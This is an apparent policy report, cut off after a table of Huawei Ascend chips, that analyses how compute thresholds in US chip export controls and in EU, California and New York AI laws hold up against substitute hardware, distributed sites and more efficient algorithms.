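# Keeping compute controls robust to hardware and algorithm substitution

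## What compute controls regulate and what counts as a substitute

Compute controls are legal rules that govern artificial intelligence through the computing power behind it. Each applies once a chip's performance, a data centre's capacity or the computation used to train a model passes a set threshold. The United States uses them to keep advanced chips away from companies in China and other countries under arms embargo. The European Union, California and New York use them to identify which AI developers have special safety duties. The threshold is a proxy for what the resulting AI can do, which is harder to observe. Substitution makes this proxy less reliable, because a developer reaches the same capability with hardware, an arrangement of hardware or an algorithm that the rule does not count.

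### Units

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that a developer uses to train a model, which means running data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs improve. Inference compute is what the finished model uses when it runs, including any long reasoning before an answer. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed, and it relates to training compute as speed relates to distance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

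An AI chip contains many small arithmetic units that work in parallel, and a cluster connects many chips with fast cables so that they can train one model together. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often state capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of a single Nvidia H100, roughly 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Ten thousand H100s at full speed would perform 10^26 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Real training runs take longer because chips are idle part of the time while they wait for data.

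### Three things the rules count

US export law classifies advanced AI chips under the code 3A090, mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* gives the TPP thresholds in that class as 4,800, 2,400 and 1,600; an H100 scores about 15,800. Chip performance also determines how officials treat a licence application. In a January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain sales to China if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, as Nvidia's H200 does.

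Export controls began to cover a site's computing capacity on 19 November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if the exporter knows the data centre will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate, at one data centre or across several linked ones. In 16-bit arithmetic that is 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 760 H100-equivalents. At full speed, that many chips would take about five months to perform 10^25 FLOP and more than four years to perform 10^26.

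Those two totals are the lines that legislators have drawn for training compute, the third object of control.

| Rule | Training line | What follows above the line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of "systemic risk": notice to the Commission, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency, safety frameworks, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
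| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and 72-hour incident reports; a published safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Notice to the government, results of adversarial tests, security of model weights | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |

The European threshold has been backed by penalties only since 2 August 2026. On that date, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). New York opened its registration portal in November, and a similar Illinois law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

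New York's definition narrowed before it became law. An earlier New York State Senate bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and separately covered models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops both the cost test and the distillation provision, so a distilled model now falls under the Act only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

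Proposals and laws differ on which operations count toward the total. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the large run that produces the base model. Fine-tuning, the smaller rounds of training that later adapt it, usually took about 1% as many operations at the time, and developers repeat it so often that measuring it each time would be a heavy burden. By contrast, New York's total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications, and so does California's, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. A recital of the EU Act also includes the generation of synthetic training data.

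### Why regulators chose compute

Heim and Koessler still make the fullest case for regulating by training compute, in a 2024 paper written when Executive Order 14110 was in force and the EU AI Act was new. A regulator who wants to find dangerous models early has few things to measure. Capability tests measure risk more directly, but they can't be run until the model exists. The number of users is known only after release. Developers can calculate training compute in advance from the planned size of the model and the amount of data, and they already do this to set their budgets. A cloud company can check the figure against its own records of chip use without seeing the customer's data or code.

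A high compute threshold was also attractive because it did not apply to universities and small companies, for which training runs that large were too expensive. At the 2024 price that Heim and Koessler assumed, $1.80 an hour for an H100, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million.

Export control relies on governments' ability to withhold hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes the usual argument that compute is detectable, because large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity; quantifiable; and excludable, because states can deny access to advanced chips. A government can stop a shipment of chips, but it has no comparable way to recall a published algorithm.

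Heim and Koessler called compute a crude proxy for risk and wanted to use it only as an initial filter. It would trigger notification and closer examination, and capability tests would then determine which safeguards a model needs. The EU's law on online platforms similarly uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to identify "very large" platforms.

Heim and Koessler also listed difficulty of circumvention among the advantages of compute thresholds. For a given model architecture and training algorithm, a developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold gets a less capable model. This argument holds the algorithm fixed, but algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler acknowledged this, classed such improvement as natural progress rather than circumvention, and proposed that regulators revise the thresholds over time. That distinction matters for judging a developer's intentions but not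 for the robustness of the rule, since a model below the threshold has the same capabilities whatever its developer's motives were.

### From hardware to risk

All three kinds of rule assume that controlled hardware yields operations, operations yield capability, and capability yields risk. The November 2026 export rule gives nearly all of this reasoning as its official justification. The Bureau of Industry and Security wants to prevent certain chips from giving data centres enough computing power to train or run advanced models, because such models could support the development of weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and other military or intelligence work.

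Heim and Koessler break the middle of the chain into smaller steps. Training compute correlates with loss, a measure of a model's prediction errors, in regular patterns known as scaling laws. Loss correlates with capability, though some abilities appear suddenly and performance on a few tasks has worsened with scale before improving again. Capability correlates with risk, though much also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Because each of these correlations is imperfect, the overall correlation between compute and risk is weaker than any one of them.

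Different substitutes break the chain at different points. Using another chip breaks the link between controlled hardware and operations if an unlisted processor can do the same arithmetic as the listed one. Spreading hardware across sites breaks the same link when a rule applies to individual sites. A developer with 1,500 H100s in one building is well above 12,000,000 TPP, but three unconnected buildings with 500 each are all below it. The clause on linked data centres is meant to address this, and its effectiveness depends on how little the sites need to communicate while they train one model.

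Neither of these moves changes a training total, because a FLOP counts the same on any digital chip. Switching to integer arithmetic doesn't help either, since the American laws cover "integer or floating-point operations". Training thresholds are vulnerable to better algorithms, which let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a model that would once have crossed 10^26 no longer does. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a related finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and call for further legislation. Better algorithms also weaken chip and site controls, though more slowly and indirectly, because each smuggled, older or unlisted chip yields more capability.

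Compute spent outside the counted run can make a model more capable without adding to the legal total. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise capability as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The state laws now count the operations when those improvements come from further training. But letting the finished model reason for longer uses inference compute, which a threshold on training compute does not cover.

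The last link, from capability to risk, can be weak even without substitution, because two equally capable models can differ greatly in the harm they do. A rule based on hardware or operation counts cannot distinguish them.

### Smuggling, false reports and redesign

Smuggling is a failure of enforcement rather than a form of substitution. A smuggler obtains a chip that the rule already covers, so better inspection would help but a better definition would not. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that in November 2026 members of Congress were examining whether officials had mishandled an investigation into the diversion of chips through Singapore. That month's export rule addresses diversion separately, by requiring a licence for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk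 of it.

The part on data centres covers a practice that had been lawful. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the gap to a 2009 advisory opinion, which the agency reaffirmed in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent, in a third country, chips that it could not import without a licence. This was a plain case of substitution, because the company could use the same hardware through an arrangement that the rule did not count, and only a change of definition could close the gap.

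False reporting is a problem of verification rather than substitution. A developer who trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and declares 9 × 10^25 has broken a rule that applies to the model. Verification is a serious weakness of the training thresholds in the EU Act and the former executive order because, as Ansari points out, they rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check.

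Redesigning a product to fall just under a threshold comes closest to substitution. Suppose a manufacturer cuts a chip's TPP from 4,900 to 4,700. The buyer loses about 4% of the performance, TPP still describes the chip correctly, and regulators could cover the chip again by lowering the threshold. But if the manufacturer lowers the regulated quantity while preserving or raising another that matters as much for AI work, such as memory bandwidth, the measure no longer tracks usefulness and the chip is a true substitute. The bandwidth limit in the January 2026 rule guards against this.

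### Robustness as a cost ratio

Almost any control has some substitute, so a control's robustness depends on how much worse the substitute is. It can be expressed as the cost of reaching a given capability by the cheapest route the rule does not count, divided by the cost of reaching it by the regulated route. A ratio near 1 means the rule is little more than an inconvenience. The routes also need to be compared on time and capability, because a developer short of money, chips or time can trade one for another.

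In a hypothetical case, a training run on controlled chips costs $100 million in rent and lasts six months. An uncontrolled chip runs at a quarter of the speed and rents for half the price, so the same number of operations costs $200 million. Rewriting the software for the new chip adds $30 million, which brings the total to $230 million and the cost ratio to 2.3. To finish in six months, the developer needs four times as many chips. If the market can supply only twice as many, the run takes a year, so the developer both spends more and finishes six months later. Alternatively, the developer can stop after six months, having spent $130 million on half the operations, and accept a weaker model.

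Suppose now that the rule is a threshold on training compute, and that a new method, which costs $10 million to develop, halves the operations and brings the run below the threshold. The total cost is $60 million, so the ratio is 0.6. Any developer would adopt the method even if no rule existed. A ratio below 1 is the worst result for a regulator, because ordinary commercial pressure then makes the rule ineffective without anyone trying to evade it.

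The ratio needed depends on what the rule requires. A ratio of 2.3 is ample for a duty to publish a safety framework, because no company would spend an extra $130 million to avoid the paperwork and a fine that New York caps at $1 million for a first violation. An export ban is harder to sustain because it closes the regulated route altogether, so the buyer weighs the $230 million against going without the model. A government that regards advanced AI as a matter of national security may well pay it.

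## How export law defines an AI chip

US officials have rewritten their definition of an AI chip several times since October 2022, usually after a manufacturer or buyer found a way around the previous version. The definition has to rely on numbers that a manufacturer can read off a data sheet, and it has to cover chips that can train and run large models without covering ordinary computers. Speed formulas for export limits date back to the 1990s, when they were applied to computers. AI chips are harder to define by speed because their usefulness also depends on how quickly they exchange data with memory and with each other.

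### The October 2022 test

The first version of class 3A090 covered a chip only if it met two conditions. First, the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to be at least 4,800. Second, its interconnect, the links that carry data from one chip to another, had to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in total, not counting traffic to and from memory. Nvidia's A100, then the main chip for AI training, narrowly met both conditions. It performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gave a product of 4,992, and its NVLink connections carried 600 GB/s.

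The interconnect condition sensibly kept graphics cards for games out of the rule. A large training run uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a data-centre chip needs fast links. A gaming card may have plenty of arithmetic power, but it usually works alone or with one or two others.

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by keeping a chip below either threshold. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which matched the A100's arithmetic speed but had links of only 400 GB/s. In 2023 it added the H800, an H100 with its links cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. The H800's arithmetic performance was more than three times the limit, but its slower links kept it outside the rule. The 2022 text also covered chips that a user could reprogram to reach 600 GB/s, so Nvidia made the lower rate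 permanent.

Buyers lost little performance by using H800s instead of H100s. Suppose a cluster of H100s spends 10% of its time waiting for data from other chips. With H800s the waiting takes 2.25 times as long, so the whole run takes about an eighth longer. Engineers can reduce this delay by sending data while the chips are calculating, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The Bureau of Industry and Security later concluded in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that some chips outside the 2022 lines offered nearly the same training capability as the chips inside them. In terms of robustness, the cost ratio was close to 1.

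### Total processing performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) received 43 public comments on its chip controls, including a complaint that only a small group of specialists could follow them. Its revised rule of October 2023 dropped the interconnect condition and simplified the arithmetic one, which became total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

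A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what a chip does when it trains or runs a neural network. Manufacturers count it as two operations, so the speeds on their data sheets already include the 2 in the formula. The legal figure excludes the higher speeds they advertise for "sparse" data, where the chip skips some of the zeros. Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second without skipping zeros, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824.

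The formula includes bit length because chips can trade precision for speed. Circuits that multiply one pair of 16-bit numbers can usually be arranged to multiply two pairs of 8-bit numbers in the same time. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, 624 trillion at 8 bits and 1,248 trillion at 4 bits, and multiplying each figure in trillions by its bit length gives a TPP of 4,992. If a chip's results differ between bit lengths, the rule uses the highest. If the rule counted only 16-bit operations, a manufacturer could disable them and sell a fast 8-bit chip with a TPP of zero. If it counted operations of any length equally, a modest chip could exceed the limit by working in 4-bit numbers.

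Weighting operations by bit length prevents a manufacturer from avoiding the limit by relabelling the same hardware, but it assumes that a 4-bit operation is worth a quarter of a 16-bit one. That was a fair approximation while developers needed 16 bits. With a TPP just under 2,400, one chip can perform about 150 trillion 16-bit operations a second, while another can perform about 600 trillion 4-bit operations. If a model works equally well at 4 bits, the second chip does four times as much useful work for the same score. Developers already run many finished models at 4 bits and train some at 8, so the same legal limit permits more AI work than it did in 2023.

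### Performance density

If the rules limited only TPP, manufacturers could avoid them by selling a powerful chip in pieces. If Nvidia cut an A100 design into three, each third would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, and a buyer could put all three on one circuit board. To prevent this, the rules also limit performance density, which is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the silicon dies that do the processing. Only dies with modern "non-planar" transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon, count towards the area. An A100 has a die of 826 mm², so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04. Each third would have a third of the TPP and a third of the area, so its density would also be 6.04.

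The rule combines the two measures in two classes.

| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Class .a contains the chips the agency most wants to withhold. Class .b is a buffer below it. An exporter may ship class .b chips after notifying the agency, unless the agency asks for a licence application. The three A100 thirds would all be in class .a.

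A smaller gap remains, because a chip with a TPP below 1,600 is not controlled at any density. A manufacturer could still divide an H100's performance among ten chips, each with a TPP of 1,582. Without the density test, four chips would have been enough. Using ten costs much more, because each chip needs its own package, memory and links. The chips also have to exchange data over slower connections than those inside a single die.

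Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt from both classes if their TPP is below 4,800. Above 4,800 they are in class .a, but the exporter can use the notification procedure. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes this procedure as a notification requirement for a small number of high-end gaming chips. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, with a TPP of about 5,280, was one of them. Within months Nvidia released a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

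The exemption serves the same purpose as the former interconnect condition, but its weakness is that it depends on the seller's intentions. A buyer can still install a gaming card in a server, although it is a poor substitute for a data-center chip. The RTX 4090, for example, has no NVLink and reads its memory at about 1,000 GB/s, under a third of the H100's rate.

### The H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, shows how closely a manufacturer can design a chip to a published threshold. The table gives the 2023 formula's results for the H20 and the earlier chips, based on Nvidia's speed specifications and commonly cited die areas.

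| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Interconnect (GB/s) | 2023 class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | about 2,000 | 600 | .a |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 900 | .a |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4,000 | 900 | None |

The A800 and H800 had the same TPP and density as the A100 and H100, so the new rule put both in class .a. The H20's TPP was 32 points, or 1.3%, below a class .b threshold. To stay out of class .b at that TPP, it also needed a density below 3.2, which meant a die of at least 740 mm². Nvidia used the H100's large die and disabled about 85% of its arithmetic speed. The rule counts disabled circuits as part of the die area, so disabling them lowered both TPP and density.

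A buyer needs 6.7 H20s to match the arithmetic performance of one H100, and therefore 6.7 times as much advanced silicon, along with more servers, space and electricity. Because of the density test, Nvidia could no longer design around the rules without a large loss of arithmetic performance. For a developer who wanted to train a large model, the H20 was therefore a much worse substitute than the H800 had been.

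The H20 matched or exceeded the H100 on the quantities that the 2023 rule left out. Its memory was faster, and because the rule no longer counted interconnect speed, Nvidia restored the full 900 GB/s that it had reduced in the H800. Memory and interconnect speed matter most when a finished model is running. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters occupies 70 gigabytes, which an H100 can read about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times. The H20 can therefore generate text for a single user about a fifth faster.

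When a chip serves many users at once, it can read the parameters once for all their requests, and arithmetic speed becomes the constraint. By the same simple calculation, the H20 keeps its lead until it handles roughly forty requests at a time. The robustness of the 2023 lines therefore depended on the buyer's workload. Measured in chips, the ratio was 6.7 for work limited by arithmetic and about 0.84 for work limited by memory. Memory-limited work was growing in importance because models had begun to generate long chains of reasoning before answering.

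### Controls on memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security began to regulate memory directly in December 2024. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor in the same package. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) justified the new controls on the ground that HBM supplies the memory capacity and bandwidth that advanced AI models need. A new class, 3A090.c, covers stacks with a bandwidth above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, the generation in the H100, delivers about 820 GB/s from roughly 120 mm², or 6.8 GB/s per square millimetre, so the threshold is low enough to cover every generation in current use.

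This class stopped Chinese chip designers from importing the HBM stacks they had been buying for their own accelerators. Chinese companies could still import an H20 with 96 gigabytes of HBM attached, because the rule treats memory already packaged with a processor as part of the processor.

That ended in April 2025, when the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, and that the company expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments. The controls now covered the two quantities that TPP omits, but through a letter to one company rather than a published rule. The letter binds only its recipient, and designers at other companies can't calculate whether a new product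 is close enough to the H20 to need a licence. The policy was also easy to reverse. In August 2025 the government agreed to license H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue.

Each of these corrections took about a year or more. The A800 was legal to export from late 2022 until the new rule of October 2023, and the H20 from early 2024 until April 2025. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security rejected requests for longer notice of new controls, arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and components. By that standard, the time it takes to correct a definition is a serious gap in the controls.

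### The January 2026 review lines

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) set a threshold for memory bandwidth. It left the 2023 classes in place, so chips in those classes still need a licence. Case-by-case review is available only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, and only for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A chip that reaches either figure still faces a presumption of denial.

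The rule names two chips that qualify. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, and so the same TPP of 15,824, but a higher memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. Both figures are about a quarter below the limits. AMD's MI325X performs 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 20,900, and has a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Its TPP is less than half a percent below the limit, which suggests that officials set the limit so that an existing product would qualify. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s.

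The definition of memory bandwidth covers memory inside and outside the processor's package, so a manufacturer cannot get under the limit by moving memory out of the package. But it excludes memory that the chip reaches over its interconnect, provided the manufacturer counts that traffic as interconnect bandwidth. The licence application must state the interconnect bandwidth, though the rule does not limit it. A designer could therefore keep local memory bandwidth at 6,400 GB/s and attach more memory through very fast links. The rule does not limit memory capacity either. In both cases, the only safeguard is that officials see the figures and can refuse the licence.

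Several conditions address problems that a performance threshold cannot solve. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment, and the applicant must explain any change in the chip's specifications since its launch. Exports of a given chip to China and Macau, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what its manufacturer has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, therefore cannot be exported under this procedure.

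The allowance is large for a popular chip. If a manufacturer had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could apply to send 500,000 to China. Running at full speed, those chips would perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over two days. The 2022 and 2023 definitions rested on the assumption that a chip below the line was harmless enough to sell in any quantity, whereas this rule does limit the number sold. But the limit rises with American demand, so it keeps China's purchases of each model below those of the United States without capping the computing power that China can accumulate.

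Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government simultaneously raised tariffs on chips at the same performance thresholds. A tariff on chips bound for the American laboratory raises the price of the licensed chip, which makes every unlisted substitute more attractive.

### The foundry presumption

All these definitions depend on someone knowing a chip's TPP and reporting it truthfully. The TPP of an Nvidia product on public sale is easy to check. Checking is much harder for a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. This weakness became obvious when dies made by the largest foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), reached the Chinese company Huawei. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites the case as an example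 of how Chinese firms use shell companies and other design firms to get around restrictions. The case involved false reporting rather than substitution, but it led to a new kind of definition.

The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in its January 2025 foundry rule that a foundry can't easily calculate a chip's TPP itself. Contracts may forbid it to examine the design files, and even with the files, the finished chip's performance is hard to work out. The bureau had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. However, chips with fewer transistors could exceed the TPP thresholds, and a customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful product.

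The 2025 rule therefore reverses the burden of proof. It applies to logic chips, which process data rather than store it, if the foundry makes them with a process of the "16/14 nanometre" generation or a newer one, or with non-planar transistors. The law presumes that every such chip is in class 3A090.a and intended for a data centre. The foundry, or the company that packages and tests the chip, needs whatever licence a class .a chip would need unless it can rebut the presumption in one of three ways:

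- The designer has government approval or meets the conditions for "authorized" status. The first approved list had 33 companies, among them Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Google's parent, Alphabet. Authorized designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, have no parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, and agree that the foundry will report on them to the agency.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the embargoed countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
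- One of 24 approved packaging companies gives the same attestation.

For products without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

Transistor count is a cruder measure than TPP, but a foundry can check it. The law approximates the count by multiplying the area of the die by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit in a square millimetre. TSMC's 7-nanometre process is commonly estimated to fit about 91 million, so a chip made with it reaches 30 billion transistors at 330 mm². The 16-nanometre process fits about 29 million, so a chip would need more than 1,000 mm², larger than any single die that standard equipment can print. The test adds up all the dies in a package, so a customer can't avoid it by packaging small dies together.

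A chip below the limit could still be an advanced AI chip, although the agency considered this very unlikely. A 150 mm² die with the H100's performance density would have a TPP of about 2,900 and a density of 19.4, which puts it firmly in class .a. Five or six of these chips would match an H100. At roughly 140 million transistors per square millimetre, each chip's transistor count under the rule would be about 21 billion. The chip would still need a licence, but once a packager had attested to the count, the presumption would no longer apply and the foundry would again depend on what the customer said about performance.

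The presumption was also legally uncertain for eighteen months. The foundry rule relied on a worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, a scheme of country quotas from the same month. In May 2025 the agency announced that it would not enforce that scheme, so a foundry could argue that the presumption had lapsed too. The November 2026 rule settled the matter. Morrison Foerster explains that it formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the presumption and narrowed the ways to rebut it.

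The narrowing depends on where the designer and its ultimate parent are located. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in South Korea's Electronic Times, explains that the two routes based on transistor counts are now closed to designers if either location is in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in one of five countries, including Singapore, that the rule singles out for diversion risk. These designers can now use only approved or authorized status. The change is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia, dividing a design into parts below the transistor limit, and ordering the parts from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. The 150 mm² die in the example above is such a part.

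For Chinese designers, the effect is close to a general ban without a licence. They could never become approved or authorized designers, and in 2025 CSIS advised them to use approved packagers outside China instead, but that route no longer exists. A Chinese company that orders a phone processor or a car chip on a 7-nanometre process must now treat it as a data-centre AI chip, however low its TPP. For these buyers, the definition now depends on the manufacturing process and who designed the chip rather than on AI performance.

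That makes it much harder to design around, since changing the chip's architecture or precision doesn't affect the result. It also imposes costs on companies that have nothing to do with AI. According to 이, the closed routes had mainly served small design firms without approved status, and six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean companies that stand to lose some of that business. A small firm in Singapore can still apply for approval, but the Bureau of Industry and Security has been slow to process applications. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the cut-off for authorized status from April to 31 December 2026, partly to give officials more time, and estimated that the extension would add 20 approved designers. After that date, an unapproved designer in Taiwan or an allied country keeps its authorized status for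 only 180 days after it applies for approval.

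## Rival digital accelerators and chips made beyond the rule's reach

A formula based on arithmetic speed can cover any digital chip, whoever designed it. The rule's reach depends on whether officials can enforce it against the companies that make, sell or use the chip. The American definition accurately describes the leading Chinese AI chips, although people often call Chinese chips a loophole in it. American officials lack power over the factories that make them.

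### Coverage of rival designs

Class 3A090 lists examples of the chips it includes, from graphics processors to programmable logic, but whether a particular chip is included depends on the thresholds. The table shows the TPP of six chips, calculated from the speeds their makers publish.

| Chip | Type | Speed (trillion operations/s) | TPP | 2023 class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v4 | AI processor | 275 at 16 bits | 4,400 | .a |
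| Google Ironwood | AI processor | 4,614 at 8 bits | 36,900 | .a |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | Wafer-scale | 12,500 at 16 bits (a tenth of the advertised speed) | 200,000 | .a |
| Groq LPU, first generation | Inference only | 750 at 8 bits | 6,000 | .a |
| Intel Stratix 10 NX | Programmable logic | 143 at 8 bits | 1,144 | None |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | Gaming card | 838 at 8 bits | 6,700 | .a, with notification |

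Google designed its tensor processing units (TPUs) only for neural networks. The TPU v4 has a TPP below 4,800, but it still belongs in class .a because its die is smaller than 600 mm², which puts its performance density above 7.3. Ironwood, the 2025 generation, exceeds both of the January 2026 limits for case-by-case review.

Cerebras makes the largest AI chip in the world, a single processor that takes up almost a whole silicon wafer and has an area of 46,225 mm². Its advertised speed depends on skipping zeros, and the legal formula doesn't count that gain. Even at a tenth of the advertised speed, the chip's TPP would be more than 40 times the limit, but its density would be only 4.3. A rule based on density alone would therefore rank it below an A100.

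Groq's chip is useful only for running finished models. It keeps the parameters in memory on the chip, which it can read at about 80,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 GB/s for the H100. The formula covers the chip because of its 8-bit arithmetic and doesn't count its memory. The memory limit in the January 2026 review policy doesn't cover the chip either, because it applies to DRAM, the type used in high-bandwidth memory, and Groq's chip has none. The chip's weakness as a substitute is that it holds only 230 megabytes, so a model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters needs about 300 chips.

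Programmable logic lets the buyer rearrange a chip's circuits after manufacture, but the wiring this requires takes up silicon and slows the chip down. Matching the arithmetic throughput of one H100 would take 14 Stratix programmable-logic chips. The rule's formula misses the Stratix, but the chip is too slow to be a serious substitute for the H100.

Gaming cards come closer. Nvidia repeated its earlier approach with the RTX 5090 D, a version for China with a TPP of about 4,750. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes how a small laboratory used the RTX 5090 to train a language model comparable to Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B for under $5,090. Ordinary training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so the card's 32 gigabytes can hold a model of about 2 billion parameters. A larger model has to be split across many cards, and training slows because they have no fast links between them. Even at full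 speed, one card would take about 760 years to perform 10^25 FLOP.

A rule that named the A100 and H100 would have missed all six chips. This matters because developers can move between designs if they do the engineering. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports running a Chinese model with 284 billion parameters on four AMD MI250 accelerators, released in 2021. They produced 89 tokens a second for one user and 1,327 a second in total for 64. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 220-billion-parameter model on 12,288 Intel processor tiles with about 90% of the ideal speed-up. The training run covered only 100 billion tokens and used roughly 6 × 10^21 FLOP, so it is evidence that Intel's hardware scales well, but not that anyone has built a frontier model on it.

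### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. The next table compares its Ascend line with two Nvidia products. The Ascend figures come mainly from *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech by a Huawei chairman, and from the research group Epoch AI. The newer date and memory bandwidth for the 960DT come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026).

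| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 12,500 | 3,200 | 2025 |
| Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 1,600 | Early 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4,000 | Late 2026 |
| Ascend 960DT | 16,000 | 9,600 | Early 2027 (planned) |
| Ascend 970 | 32,000 | 14,400 | Late 2028 (planned) |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | 2024 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 8,000 | 2025 |

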